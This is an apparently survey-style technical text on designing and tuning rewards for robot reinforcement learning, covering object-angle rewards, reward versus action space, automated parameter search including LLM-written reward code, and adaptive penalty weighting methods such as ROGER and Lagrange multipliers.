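Zhu, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attached servo motors to a valve, a box that spins on its long axis, and a door. Each motor measured the object's angle and also turned the object back after every attempt. For the valve and the box, the reward was

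r = −|Δθ| + 10·[|Δθ| < 0.1] + 50·[|Δθ| < 0.05]

where Δθ is the angle to the target in radians and each bracket is 1 when the condition inside it holds. The reward starts at about −3.1 with the object half a turn away and rises to almost 60 at the target. The bonuses require accuracies of 5.7° and 2.9°, whereas an attempt counted as successful if the error stayed below 20° for a fifth of the time.

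The same algorithm also trained a different hand, with four fingers and 16 joints, to turn the valve in a comparable time. The valve's angle can define the reward for either hand, but a pose taught for the nine-joint hand would have been useless on the 16-joint one.

Zhu and colleagues also moved the hand through the task 20 times, which reduced training to between two and three hours. Their method uses these recordings to pull the policy towards the demonstrated actions, but it still computes the reward from the object. An operator can therefore guide the robot by hand without defining success as reaching the final hand pose.

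*Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) trained a three-fingered hand to turn a valve from random starting positions, with a motor supplying the valve's angle for the reward. The policy received camera images in one version and the angle in the other. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates* (2016) trained two arms that shared their data to pull open doors, each with an inertial unit on its back.

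| Task on hardware | Source of the object's angle | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a valve by 180° | Servo motor | 7.4 hours |
| Flip a box by 180° | Servo motor | 4.1 hours |
| Open a door with a soft handle | Servo motor | 15.6 hours |
| Turn a valve from random positions, policy sees images | Motor | 20 hours |
| Turn a valve from random positions, policy receives the angle | Motor | 3 hours |
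| Pull open a door with a hook | Inertial unit | 2.5 hours with two arms |

The robots and learning algorithms differ, so the training times can't be used to rank the rewards. The two valve runs with random starts are comparable, and they used the same reward. Learning from images took almost seven times as long because the policy had to infer the valve's angle from the images. Once trained, the image policy can run without the motor, but training it further with the same reward would still require the motor.

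The robot opened the door with a hook in all 20 test attempts. The reward for this task has three parts: minus the distance from the hand to the handle, a term for how close the door is to its open orientation, and a small penalty for effort. The second term is zero while the door is closed. During training, the reward stayed near zero for a while because the robots had learned to place the hook near the handle but not to pull. The first term slightly discourages pulling, because it measures the distance to where the handle is when the door is closed, and the hand has to leave that position to open the door.

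An inertial unit is easier to attach than an encoder but less suited to an ordinary door. The hinge is vertical, so the direction of gravity relative to the unit does not change as the door opens. The program has to estimate the door's angle from the gyroscope, which drifts, or use another reference such as a magnetometer. *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning* (2016) used a similar sensor in a door handle as the accurate baseline for a reward learned from video.

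Instruments can also alter the task. *Model Predictive Actor-Critic* (2021) measured a valve's angle with an unpowered servo mounted under it. The servo's 353.5-to-1 gearbox resisted turning so strongly that generally only large hand movements turned the valve, and the hand's flexible finger joints twisted instead. A reward based on the hand's motors might have counted that effort as progress, while the valve's encoder correctly registered little rotation. But the robot had to learn with a much stiffer valve than the designer would otherwise have chosen. An encoder without a gearbox would avoid the added stiffness.

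The object's angle works well together with a weaker term for the robot's own joints. In the "Turn" task of Ahn and colleagues, the reward is

r = −5|Δθ| − ‖q_nom − q‖ − ‖q̇‖ + 10·[|Δθ| < 0.25] + 50·[|Δθ| < 0.1]

q_nom is a normal resting pose of the hand. If all nine joints are 0.3 radians away from it, the robot loses 0.9 points per step, the same penalty as leaving the object 10° farther from the target. The joint term therefore discourages contorted fingers but does not determine whether the task succeeds. The "Screw" task uses the same reward with a target angle that keeps moving, so the hand has to keep turning the object.

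Recent work still uses rewards of this type. In *Image-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsically Motivated Stimuli* (2024), a real gripper with four joints learned to turn a valve using a reward based on the distance to the target angle, plus a curiosity reward. In simulation, *DexMani* (2026) rewards unscrewing a bottle cap according to the cap's angle, up to 7 radians, slightly more than a full turn.

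Some published formulas need checking before anyone copies them. As printed, the door reward of Zhu and colleagues subtracts the square of the door's angle from closed, so it would be highest with the door shut. The robot learned to open the door, so the experiment presumably used another sign or reference angle. *Learning to Compose Hierarchical Object-Centric Controllers for Robotic Manipulation* (2020) describes a reward for progress in turning a screw but prints the current error minus the previous one, which would reward turning it the wrong way. Simple subtraction can also give the wrong distance for angles that can go all the way round. A valve at 350° is 20° from a target of 10°, but subtraction gives 340°.

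An object that can move freely has no hinge angle to measure. In their later study, Zhu and colleagues needed only one angle to compute the reward for a three-pronged valve, but two coordinates and an angle for a similar object that could slide around a box. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Policies from Experience and Imitation*, used a robot hand with a sensor in each of its 24 joints, but still put infrared markers on the tube it manipulated so that motion capture could track the tube.

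Doors in ordinary houses have no encoders to measure their angle. A robot that grips the handle firmly could calculate the angle from its own joint positions, because its hand then moves on a circle around the hinge. With the handle 80 cm from the hinge, a 2.6 mm hand error corresponds to about 0.2° of door angle. The calculation fails if the hand slips off, since the robot could then earn the reward by swinging its empty gripper along the same arc. A touch sensor would again have to confirm the grip.

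### Reward space and action space

In papers that contrast "joint space" with "task space", the terms often refer to the action space, which determines what the policy commands, such as joint angles or hand positions. The reward space determines how the program measures success, and a designer can choose it separately. The most common combination in reaching tasks is joint commands with a task-space reward.

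In *Reinforcement Learning Experiments and Benchmark for Solving Robotic Reaching Tasks* (2020), for example, the policies, including those for a physical arm, command changes in joint angles, while the reward is minus the squared distance from the tip to the target. Chen, Schomaker and Cruz (2024), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Continuous Robotic Reaching Tasks*, use the same combination for a Baxter arm that learns in simulation, but their reward changes in steps as the tip gets closer. They point out that the goal does not require specific joint angles.

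Bellegarda and Byl compare joint space with task space, but only for actions. In one task, their simulated Robosimian has to skate straight ahead on passive wheels, and the reward is its forward speed for both kinds of action. Policies that moved the skates directly learned much faster than policies that set the 28 joint motors. After 10 million steps, the joint-space policies still earned less reward and often collided, which ended the attempt early. The task-space policies also had an easier problem, because they could move each skate only sideways by up to 10 cm and turn it by up to 0.3 radians, while the joint-space policies could use the full range of every joint. The result therefore supports restricting the actions sensibly, but it doesn't show which reward to use.

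*CRoSS* (2026), a set of simulated tasks, has one reaching task with joint commands and another with hand movements. Both rewards use the distance from the arm's tip to the goal, but the joint version gives its reward only at the end of an attempt, while the other gives one after every step. A difference in learning speed could therefore come from the timing of the reward rather than the type of command.

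No published hardware experiment appears to change only the reward space while keeping the robot, actions and learning algorithm the same. The case against a single joint target for a reaching task therefore rests on geometry. Geometry is enough to prove that this reward ranks some poses wrongly, but not to determine how often that would harm a real robot's learning. For example, a robot that always starts near the taught pose might never try the other elbow direction.

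Confusing the two spaces can also put a joint target into a reward by accident. Lewis, Moll and Kavraki (2019), in *How Much Do Unstated Problem Constraints Limit Deep Robotic Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a simulated UR5 arm to reach points in space with the reward

r = −‖f(q) − x*‖ − ‖a‖² + 100·[tip within 10 cm of x*]

The middle term is a common penalty for large actions. With speed or torque commands, it encourages gentle movement, but in this experiment the action a was the list of desired joint angles, so the term rewards closeness to the pose in which every angle is zero. Commanding a single joint to 90° subtracts 2.5 points per step, more than the distance term can subtract on an arm with a reach of less than a metre. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge this objection but keep the penalty by analogy with speed and torque control. The bonus of 100 still makes reaching the goal worthwhile,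 but until the robot finds the goal, it is rewarded mostly for keeping its joints near zero. Penalising the change in the commanded angles from one step to the next would discourage jerky movement without this side effect.

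## Giving the reward parameters and searching for their values

Almost every reward so far contains numbers that a designer had to choose. The docking robot earns 150 points a second for charging, and the first bonus for turning a valve starts at 0.1 radians from the target. Designers rarely get such numbers right without testing them, because the best values depend on how noisy the sensors are, what the motors can do and which learning algorithm trains the policy. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they design rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results are suboptimal.

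The alternative is to fix only the form of the reward and leave the numbers open:

R_θ(o, a) = θ₁r₁(o, a) + θ₂r₂(o, a) + …

Each r is one term, such as the distance to the goal or a collision, and θ is the list of adjustable numbers. θ can also include numbers inside the terms, such as the radius of the goal. The designer then only has to supply a plausible range for each number and a way of telling which values produce a good robot, without knowing how many centimetres of distance a collision is worth.

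### Kinds of parameters

| Parameter | Example | What it should match |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | Points lost per collision | The importance of the term, its units and its typical size |
| Threshold | "Within 2 cm of the target" | The accuracy the task needs, and the sensor's error near that distance |
| Length scale | ℓ in exp(−(d/ℓ)²) | The sensor's error for a short scale, the starting distance for a long one |
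| Set point | A walking speed of 0.5 m/s | What the robot can reach, and any constant offset in the reading |
| Duration | Three detections in a row | How long false readings last, and how fast the robot can move |

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so a search can keep one weight fixed. However, many learning algorithms work badly if the rewards are very large or very small overall.

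The parameters of a reward can include durations, which are easy to forget. In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) generate the reward from a task description that uses words such as "always" and "eventually". The condition "distance below 0.2" gets the score 0.2 − d at each step, where d is the distance. "Always" takes the lowest score over the attempt, and "eventually" takes the highest. Some languages of this kind require a time limit for every part of the task. The paper warns that a robot whose hardware is too slow for the limit may then find no behaviour that satisfies the description, even though it could do the task given more time.

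Time limits are optional in the paper's own language, but omitting them can make the score sensitive to sensor noise. One of the paper's tasks is to "eventually always" stay near a goal. In a finite attempt, the score for this task depends only on how close the robot is to the goal at the last step, because the requirement is easiest to satisfy when "always" starts there. One bad final reading could therefore decide the score for the whole attempt. Requiring the robot to stay near the goal for the last second would base the score on more readings.

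The same task requires the robot to stay clear of obstacles at all times, so the lowest clearance reading sets that part of the score. If the true clearance is constant and 200 readings have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1 cm, the lowest reading is on average about 2.7 cm too low. The designer has to allow for this when choosing the threshold.

### Choosing a length scale

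A common reward for reaching a target is

r = exp(−(d/ℓ)²)

where d is the measured distance and ℓ the length scale. Suppose the sensor is off by 1 cm. With ℓ = 0.5 cm, a robot exactly at the goal can get a reward of only 0.02. With ℓ = 5 cm it gets 0.96, but so does a robot that is truly 1 cm away and has a perfect reading.

One can also calculate the average reward. If the robot moves along one axis and the error is Gaussian with standard deviation σ,

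average r = ℓ/√(ℓ² + 2σ²) · exp(−d²/(ℓ² + 2σ²))

where d is now the true distance. The noise lowers the peak and widens it. With σ = 1 cm and ℓ = 0.5 cm, the peak falls from 1 to 0.33 and the length scale becomes 1.5 cm. No choice of ℓ can bring it below √2 σ, or 1.4 cm.

The average reward at the goal differs from the average 1 cm away by 0.12 with ℓ = 0.5 cm, 0.13 with ℓ = 2 cm and 0.035 with ℓ = 5 cm. The standard deviation of the reward at the goal is 0.36, 0.20 and 0.05 for the same three values. Setting ℓ to 0.5 cm therefore makes the reward noisier than setting it to 2 cm, without separating the two positions any better. The reward is least noisy with ℓ = 5 cm, but a small penalty for effort could outweigh a difference of 0.035. A reasonable starting value for ℓ is about twice the sensor's error.

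But a length scale of 2 cm gives no guidance from across the table. Adding a coarse term solves this, as the rewards for error-free readings show:

| True distance | ℓ = 0.5 cm | ℓ = 5 cm | ℓ = 20 cm | Half ℓ = 20 cm, half ℓ = 2 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 cm | 0.02 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 2 cm | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 cm | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
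| 20 cm | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

Jin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Aerial Manipulation via Contextual Contrastive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, use such a pair for a small drone that picks up containers with a hook. The reward for bringing the hook to the handle is

r_hook = 0.3 exp(−10d) + 0.3 exp(−0.5d)

with d in metres, so the length scales are 10 cm and 2 m. Flying from 2 m to 1 m away adds 0.07 points per step, nearly all from the coarse term. Covering the last 10 cm adds 0.19 from the fine term and only 0.01 from the coarse one. The drone learned in simulation and then flew without further training. Motion capture supplied its position, so this reward has not had to work with on-board sensors.

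### Penalties that start at a threshold

Jin and colleagues also penalise abrupt commands, high speed and tilting, but only beyond a limit:

c = λ · max(0, x − x_limit)

Here x is the size of the change in command, the speed or the tilt angle, and λ is the weight. (The penalties are switched off early in training, which is a simple case of changing weights during a run.)

To test the idea, Jin and colleagues trained the hooking stage in simulation with weights of 0.02, 0.2 and 2.0 on abrupt commands. With the threshold, the drone learned the task at all three weights, although 2.0 is more than three times the 0.6 points per step that perfect hooking earns. Without the threshold, it learned only at 0.02, and even then learning became unstable towards the end. At the two larger weights, it gave very smooth commands but did not do the task.

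The threshold helps because a drone that stays below it receives no penalty, whatever the weight. The designer then mainly has to choose the threshold, which is easier to judge than a weight. Changing the threshold had little effect on the task reward, and lower thresholds gave smoother commands. If x comes from a sensor, the threshold should also be above the noise, so that jitter alone isn't penalized.

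A penalty of this kind reduces speeding but does not enforce the limit. In real flights with a speed limit of 0.8 m/s, the drone averaged 0.80 m/s and flew faster than 0.9 m/s for 30% of the trajectory. Without the penalty, it averaged 1.10 m/s and exceeded 0.9 m/s for 75%. A designer who needs a firm limit should set the penalty's threshold well below that limit or have the controller enforce it.

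### Scoring parameters by a separate measure

A search must not choose parameters by the reward they produce. If it did, it could raise the weight of a positive term and get a higher return from exactly the same behaviour. It needs a separate measure of task success, G, and looks for

θ* = the θ that gives the highest G(π_θ)

where π_θ is the policy that results from training on R_θ. G can be too sparse to learn from directly, because only the search uses it. On hardware, a person could count the goals scored, for example.

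Comparisons between rewards also need a measure of success separate from the reward used in training. Li and colleagues report that their temporal-logic rewards produced better policies than two handwritten ones, but they measured quality by the temporal-logic score, which their own policies had been trained on. A positive score means that the robot completed the task, so counting positive scores would have been a fairer comparison.

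G also has to distinguish between failures. Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, searched for a reward that would get a simulated humanoid to stand up to a height of about 1.4 m. Few policies got that far, but many stopped at 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 m, probably after learning to sit up or rise to one knee. A yes-or-no measure would have counted all of these as equal failures, so the search scored each policy by the height it reached.

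### The search, step by step

1. Choose a range for each parameter and a measure G of task success.
2. Draw a first batch of parameter values at random.
3. Train one policy from scratch with each set of values.
4. Run each finished policy for a number of attempts and record its average G.
5. Pass all the values and scores so far to an optimiser, which proposes new values.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the budget runs out, then keep the values with the highest score.

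Common optimisers need only the scores, not a formula linking them to the parameters. CMA-ES draws new values around the best ones so far and adjusts how widely it spreads them. Gaussian process bandits fit a smooth surface to the scores, estimate how uncertain it is at each point, and try values where the score might be high. With either method, each batch of policies has to be small compared with the whole search, or most policies will have started training before the optimiser has any scores to use.

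The winning score usually overstates the policy's true success rate, because the search favors policies that were lucky in testing as well as good ones. Suppose 1,000 sets of values all produce policies with a true success rate of 80%, and the search tests each policy in 50 attempts. The best score will be about 96%. The designer should therefore test the winning policy again in new attempts, and preferably retrain with the same values a few times as well.

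### AutoRL

*Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (Chiang, Faust and colleagues, 2018) applied this search to a wheeled robot with a laser range finder. One task was to reach a point 5 to 10 m away, and the other was to follow a long path marked by waypoints. The reward for reaching a point had six weights, for time, distance to the goal, collisions, turning, clearance from obstacles and arrival. The parameters of the path reward were four weights, a clearance threshold, and the radius and spacing of the waypoints.

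The search ran 1,000 trials, 100 at a time, with 5 million training steps each. It first tuned the reward with the neural network's size fixed, then tuned the network's size with the best reward fixed. In three simulated buildings that the robot had not trained in, the success rates were:

| Task | AutoRL | Hand-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a path | 98.7% | 88.3% |
| Reach a point | 89% | 86.5% |

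If each building had 100 test runs, the difference in the first row is about five standard errors and the difference in the second is about one. The paper's headline gains of 23% and 26% are over navigation methods that do not learn. AutoRL also tuned the network, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

The hand-tuned policies often twirled, alternating between forward and reverse. Reversing is risky because the range finder covers only 220 degrees and cannot detect obstacles behind the robot. The AutoRL policies drove smoothly forward. Chiang and colleagues found that path following was very sensitive to the radius and spacing of the waypoints. The robot learned it well only once the search included both. The search selected a radius of 37 cm and a spacing of 1.8 m. The simulated position error had a standard deviation of 10 cm, so the robot could usually determine whether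 it was within that radius of a waypoint.

However, including the radius partly breaks the rule about a separate measure, because path following is measured by the share of waypoints the robot reaches, and a larger radius raises that share without better driving. The radius stayed modest, and the test success rates are better evidence than the training scores. For reaching a point, the paper gives the goal radius as 25 cm but also lists 1 m among the values the search found, so it is unclear which was used to score the trials.

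The weights are hard to interpret. The penalty for a collision is 0.12 points in one task and 34 in the other, although the robot has to avoid walls in both. In the first task the robot also receives 0.67 points per step for every metre of clearance, which presumably provides most of the incentive to avoid walls. Copying a single weight from one reward to another is therefore unlikely to help.

On a real Fetch robot, the path-following policy drove an 80 m path three times without a collision and got through a narrow corridor in all four attempts. The robot tests did not include a hand-tuned policy for comparison.

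Faust and colleagues then tested the search on four standard simulated tasks, using rewards with three or four weights for progress, effort, impacts and staying alive. They trained up to 1,000 policies per search, again 100 at a time. Policies trained with rewards from the search travelled farther or reached higher than those trained with hand-tuned rewards. The largest reported gain, 489%, is for a humanoid that had to travel as far as possible, but that gain is relative to a search that kept the standard reward and tuned learning settings such as the learning rate.

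The best weights also seem to depend on the learning algorithm. For the travelling humanoid, the search found similar weights for speed and effort (0.91 and 0.99) with the SAC algorithm, but a much lower weight for speed than for effort (0.19 and 0.49) with PPO. With only one search per algorithm, this difference could be due to chance, but a designer who changes the algorithm should expect to retune the weights.

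### Language models that write reward code

AutoRL can change the numbers in a reward but not its form. In *Eureka*, GPT-4, a language model, writes the whole reward function as a program. It receives a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines the available variables. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate programs, and a simulated robot trains on each. The program that scores best on a separate measure of success goes back to GPT-4, along with a record of how each term's value changed during training, and GPT-4 writes 16 new versions. This continues for five rounds. The whole procedure runs five times, for a total of 400 training runs per task.

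GPT-4 gets more information from the record of individual terms than it would from a single score. In one example, for rotating an object in a robot hand, GPT-4 changed a scale factor in the rotation term from 20 to 30, replaced the formula for the distance term and added a penalty for spinning faster than 0.5. But the penalty, as printed, is largest just above that limit, so a robot that exceeds the limit can reduce its penalty by spinning the object even faster. A search keeps such a mistake if the task score improves anyway, which is a good reason for a person to read the winning program.

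Ma and colleagues report that the generated rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, or 24 tasks, but the detailed results describe the generated rewards on those tasks as better than or on par with the human ones. The training settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which put the generated ones at a disadvantage.

*Eureka* relies on many rounds of training. In *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models*, Turcato, Iovino and colleagues (2025) instead try to get a usable reward in one attempt. They use the reward −d + b, where b is a bonus for touching the object, to show what can go wrong. In their test the robot always touched the object, so b was a constant. It learned well with b = 1 but much worse with b = 10.

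Even when such a constant leaves the best policy unchanged, it can make learning harder. At a discount factor of 0.99, b = 10 adds as much as 1,000 points to the return the learning algorithm must estimate, which makes differences of a few points hard to distinguish from estimation error. If reaching the target ends the attempt, the bonus also discourages finishing, as a positive offset does.

Their solution is a success bonus so large that the other weights matter less:

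R_success = 10 · T · max(B, 1)

T is the maximum number of steps, and B is the sum of the positive terms at that moment. With T = 1,000, the bonus is at least 10,000 points. If the positive terms are highest at success, the bonus is at least ten times the total reward the robot has collected until then. This worked on ten simulated tasks, with high success rates on most of them. It would be dangerous on a robot with a noisy success detector, because a single false positive would add more reward than a whole attempt of real progress.

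GPT-4 also writes the success test from conditions the user describes. If the same test is used to score the finished policy, a misunderstanding of the task can go unnoticed. Turcato and colleagues demonstrated some of the policies on a real two-armed robot but gave no success rates for it.

*DrEureka* (2024), in which a language model designed both the reward and the range of physical conditions in the simulator, has the clearest hardware result. On several kinds of real terrain, a four-legged robot trained this way walked 34% faster and 20% farther than one trained with a human-designed set-up. The two set-ups differed in both parts, so the comparison doesn't show how much the reward contributed.

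In both of these studies the robots trained in simulation, so they never had to compute the reward from their own sensors. *MLREF* (2026), a method for reusing parts of generated rewards, still prompts the language model to use "useful variables from the environment", which in a simulator can include an object's exact position. To train a robot on hardware, the designer would have to list only quantities the robot can measure, preferably with the size of their errors, so that the model can set suitable thresholds and length scales.

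### The cost of a search

Hundreds of training runs are practical in a simulator but rarely on a robot. Training the 1,000 agents in the navigation study took 12 days on parallel computers. The simulated robot acted five times a second, so one real robot would need about 32 years to take the same number of steps. A search the size of *Eureka*'s, with 400 runs, would take 33 days without a break on the four-legged robot that learned to walk in two hours, including resets. It would take more than six years on the arm that needed six days to learn to lift a block.

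Some methods need fewer training runs. Naver Labs Europe's *fast adaptation of reinforcement learned robot navigation skills to human preferences* describes a policy that takes the navigation parameters as input, so a user can change them after training. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) replaces reinforcement learning with a language model that rewrites the robot's control program after every attempt. Each revision takes one attempt instead of a full training run, but according to the paper, peak performance will probably be lower on tasks that benefit from large-scale training.

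People who tune a reward by hand often find that a change fixes the robot's behaviour in one room and breaks it in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each environment. A program then infers the common reward that best explains them all, assuming that each one produces good behaviour in its own environment. In studies with a grid world and a robot arm, this method took participants 51% less time on average than writing one reward for all environments, and the resulting reward had 70% less regret in new environments. The robots planned their movements instead of learning them, so participants did not have to wait for a training run after each change.

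Designers can also rule out bad parameter values before training. They can record sensor readings from a few successes and near misses, compute the reward with different values, and discard those that give near misses as much reward as successes. This catches a badly chosen length scale or threshold, but designers cannot use it to predict what a robot will learn to exploit.

Larger searches are usually run in a simulator, and the resulting parameter values are then used on the robot. The values carry over only if the simulated sensors have errors like the real ones. If the simulated distance readings are perfect, the search may choose ℓ = 0.5 cm, which works badly with a real error of 1 cm. The simulator should therefore compute the reward from readings with realistic noise, offset, delay and gaps, but compute G from the exact state.

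Chiang and colleagues simulated noise in the range finder, the position estimate and the wheel speeds, but the real robot still turned more than the simulated one. They suspect the cause is the delay between sensing and moving, which is easy to leave out of a simulation.

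## Adjusting the parameters while the robot learns

A physical robot rarely has time for many training runs to search for good parameter values. A program can instead start with rough values and adjust them during a single run, which also saves tuning by hand. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, cite a legged-robot reward with 16 terms and 11 distinct values, and estimate that changing one setting may take four more training runs.

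A fixed parameter value may suit only part of a training run. Early in training, a penalty for effort can teach the robot to stand still, but once the robot can walk, the same penalty makes its gait smoother. A strong penalty for tilting protects a robot that is still learning to balance, but may slow it down once it can balance.

A program that changes the reward during training needs a signal to determine when to change it and by how much. On a physical robot, this signal usually comes from the same sensors as the reward. A sensor error can then affect learning twice, once through the computed reward and once through the changes to the reward's weights.

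### ROGER

Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong call their method ROGER, short for Reward-Oriented Gains via Embodied Regulation. The designer gives a limit for each penalty instead of a weight. For a walking robot, the reward is

R = λ₀v − λ₁|roll| − λ₂|pitch|

where v is the forward speed, roll is sideways tilt and pitch is forward or backward tilt. Both limits, τ₁ and τ₂, are 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees (the paper rounds this to 10).

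The program estimates how large each penalty currently gets. Writing P₁ and P₂ for these estimates, it calculates

S = (P₁/τ₁)² + (P₂/τ₂)²

Δ = min(S, 1)

λ₀ = 1 − Δ

λᵢ = Δ(Pᵢ/τᵢ)²/S

For an estimated roll of 0.1 and pitch of 0.05, the two squared ratios are 0.25 and 0.0625, so Δ is 0.3125. The weights, which always add up to 1, are then 0.6875 for speed, 0.25 for roll and 0.0625 for pitch.

| Estimated roll | Estimated pitch | Weight of speed | Weight of roll | Weight of pitch |
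|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.6875 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.1875 | 0.5625 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Because of the squares, the weights change slowly when the robot is far from its limits and quickly when it is close. In the last row, speed no longer counts, and the robot learns only to tilt less.

The estimates P₁ and P₂ should allow for the random variation the robot adds to its movements to explore. The paper's formula is the average penalty minus three standard deviations. This must be a sign error, because the stated purpose is to cover 99.9% of the exploration, which requires adding them. The appendix lists the weight formulas of several methods but does not repeat this one. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong use plain roll and pitch on their conference poster, with no standard deviation.

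Reimplementations of the method should add the three standard deviations to the average, not subtract them. Suppose the roll averages 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the pitch averages 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01. Adding gives the estimates of 0.10 and 0.05 from the example. Subtracting gives −0.02 and −0.01, which leaves speed with a weight of 0.9875. With subtraction, a robot that started to wobble more would at first appear safer.

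ROGER recalculates the weights for every time step of an attempt. It can do this because the robot's controller produces a fixed rhythm without sensor feedback, so a given time step falls at about the same point in the stride in every attempt. ROGER compares each time step across the last eight attempts. If the robot always leans left at one point in its stride, the roll penalty gets more weight at that point, and speed keeps its weight elsewhere.

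### ROGER in simulation

Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong compared ROGER with five other kinds of reward on a simulated Unitree B1, a four-legged robot that weighs 60 kg. Each method trained for 500 episodes (attempts), with more than ten repetitions. For the competing methods, they searched over settings and picked ones that gave high speed and few violations. Three methods kept the robot almost entirely within its tilt limits:

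| Method | Final speed | Time steps outside the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | About 0.3 m/s | 3 in 25,000 |
| CRPO | About 0.3 m/s | 0 in 25,000 |
| ROGER | 0.6 m/s | 1 in 50,000 |

CRPO trains only on speed while every penalty is below its limit. When a penalty exceeds its limit, CRPO trains only on reducing that penalty. ROGER adjusts its weights gradually, which may explain why its robot ended up faster than CRPO's, although the experiment does not isolate this effect. ROGER's robot walked about as fast as one trained on speed alone, which tilted by more than 30 degrees.

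The differences in violations are too small to rank the three methods. A run of 500 episodes with 50 steps each has 25,000 steps, so the counts may also cover only one or two of the repetitions. The paper also gives violation probabilities, but they do not match the counts. Three in 25,000 is about one in 8,000, whereas the printed probability for fixed weights is 2 × 10⁻¹². Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong's abstract gives the speed gain as "up to 50%", but 0.6 m/s is 100% faster than 0.3 m/s.

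The controller is probably part of the reason the violation counts are low. It changes its parameters only between attempts, so its movements stay smooth even while it explores. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong cite an earlier study in which a four-legged robot trained with CRPO committed about 960 violations per 1,000 episodes, whereas CRPO had none in their own set-up.

The best evidence that ROGER simplifies tuning is that the simulated robot never fell with different combinations of limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 radians. With fixed weights, low penalties made the robot faster but it often fell, while high penalties made it slow. ROGER still depends on other settings, and very high learning rates caused failures.

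ROGER was less effective at preventing accidents on robots that are harder to balance. With PPO, a common learning algorithm, a simulated one-legged hopper travelled about 25% farther than with the standard reward and used less than half the torque, but it still fell. A two-legged walker travelled almost twice as far as with the standard reward. Of four such robots, the walker was the only one that travelled significantly farther with ROGER than with CRPO.

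The paper also includes a proof that the speed reward increases during training, assuming that every update raises the total reward, the best behaviour has no penalty, and small changes to the policy have small effects. A noisy update on a real robot can lower the reward, so the proof does not guarantee safety.

### ROGER on the robot

The physical B1 learned to walk from scratch in 300 episodes, which took almost an hour including resets. It completed five trials without falling and stayed within its tilt limits. It walked at 0.1 m/s by episode 50 and at 0.3 m/s by episode 250, about 40 minutes in. The robot had to drag a 15 kg wheeled frame with ropes to catch it if it fell. The ropes were slack, so they did not hold it up.

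Around episode 220 the robot began to rock in both directions. ROGER lowered the weight on speed and raised the two penalties. Over the next five episodes the robot changed its gait, slowing slightly and rocking less. With fixed weights, a designer would have had to notice the problem, stop the run and choose new weights.

In further runs, the robot learned to walk on gravel, with a shifting load, over steps and on a lubricated whiteboard. The steps were too difficult to learn from scratch, so the researchers started that run from a gait in which the robot trotted on the spot.

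Five trials of 300 episodes without a fall are good evidence that the method can protect a heavy robot, but no other method ran on the hardware, so the trials don't show that it is better than fixed weights. The physical robot's speed at episode 250 matched the simulation. The simulated robot then doubled its speed by episode 500, but the physical trials ended at episode 300, so nobody knows whether the physical robot would have done the same.

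### When one camera supplies everything

One tracking camera at the front of the robot measured its speed, roll and pitch. This helped on the whiteboard, where the robot learned to slide forward. Its feet slipped there, so a speed estimated from them would have been unreliable.

A constant error in the speed does little harm, since it adds the same amount to every attempt the program compares. A constant error in the tilt is worse. If the camera is mounted crookedly, for example, its roll reading might be 0.05 radians (3 degrees) too high. In the worked example, this could raise the roll estimate from 0.10 to 0.15, which would reduce the weight of speed from 0.6875 to 0.375. The robot could then lower the measured penalty by leaning 3 degrees the other way. The limits would also shift, so the robot would reach one at a true tilt of 9 degrees and the other at 14.

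Measurement errors that affect speed and tilt together are the most dangerous. If the camera froze while the robot was walking upright at 0.3 m/s, the measured reward would stay high during a fall, and ROGER would not increase the penalties. A separate inertial unit on the body would give readings that disagreed with the camera's, and the program could then discard the attempt before updating the policy or the weights.

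Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong exclude limits on quantities such as global position, which can accumulate over time. For example, if the limit is 2 m from the starting point and the position estimate drifts by 1.4 m while the robot walks on the spot, the squared ratio is 0.49 and speed loses almost half its weight. After 2 m of drift, speed has no weight. The robot can then lower the penalty only by walking away from where it really is to cancel the error in its position estimate.

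### Penalty weights that rise when a limit is broken

Lagrange multipliers are the classical way to turn a limit into a weight. The designer asks for the highest return for which the average penalty stays below τ. The program trains the policy on the reward minus λ times the penalty, and after each update it also changes λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(P − (τ − δ)))

P is the current estimate of the penalty, η is a step size and δ is an optional safety margin. The weight rises while the penalty is too high and falls when the robot is safely below the limit. In the comparison with ROGER, this method appears as primal-dual optimisation (PDO).

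The weight responds slowly because it changes in small steps. With τ = 0.2, δ = 0, η = 0.5 and an estimated tilt of 0.3, it rises by 0.05 per update and needs 20 updates to get from 0 to 1, while the robot keeps breaking the limit. If the tilt then drops to 0.15, the weight needs 40 updates to return to zero, and the robot may be too cautious in the meantime. A larger η makes both changes faster but can cause the weight to swing back and forth.

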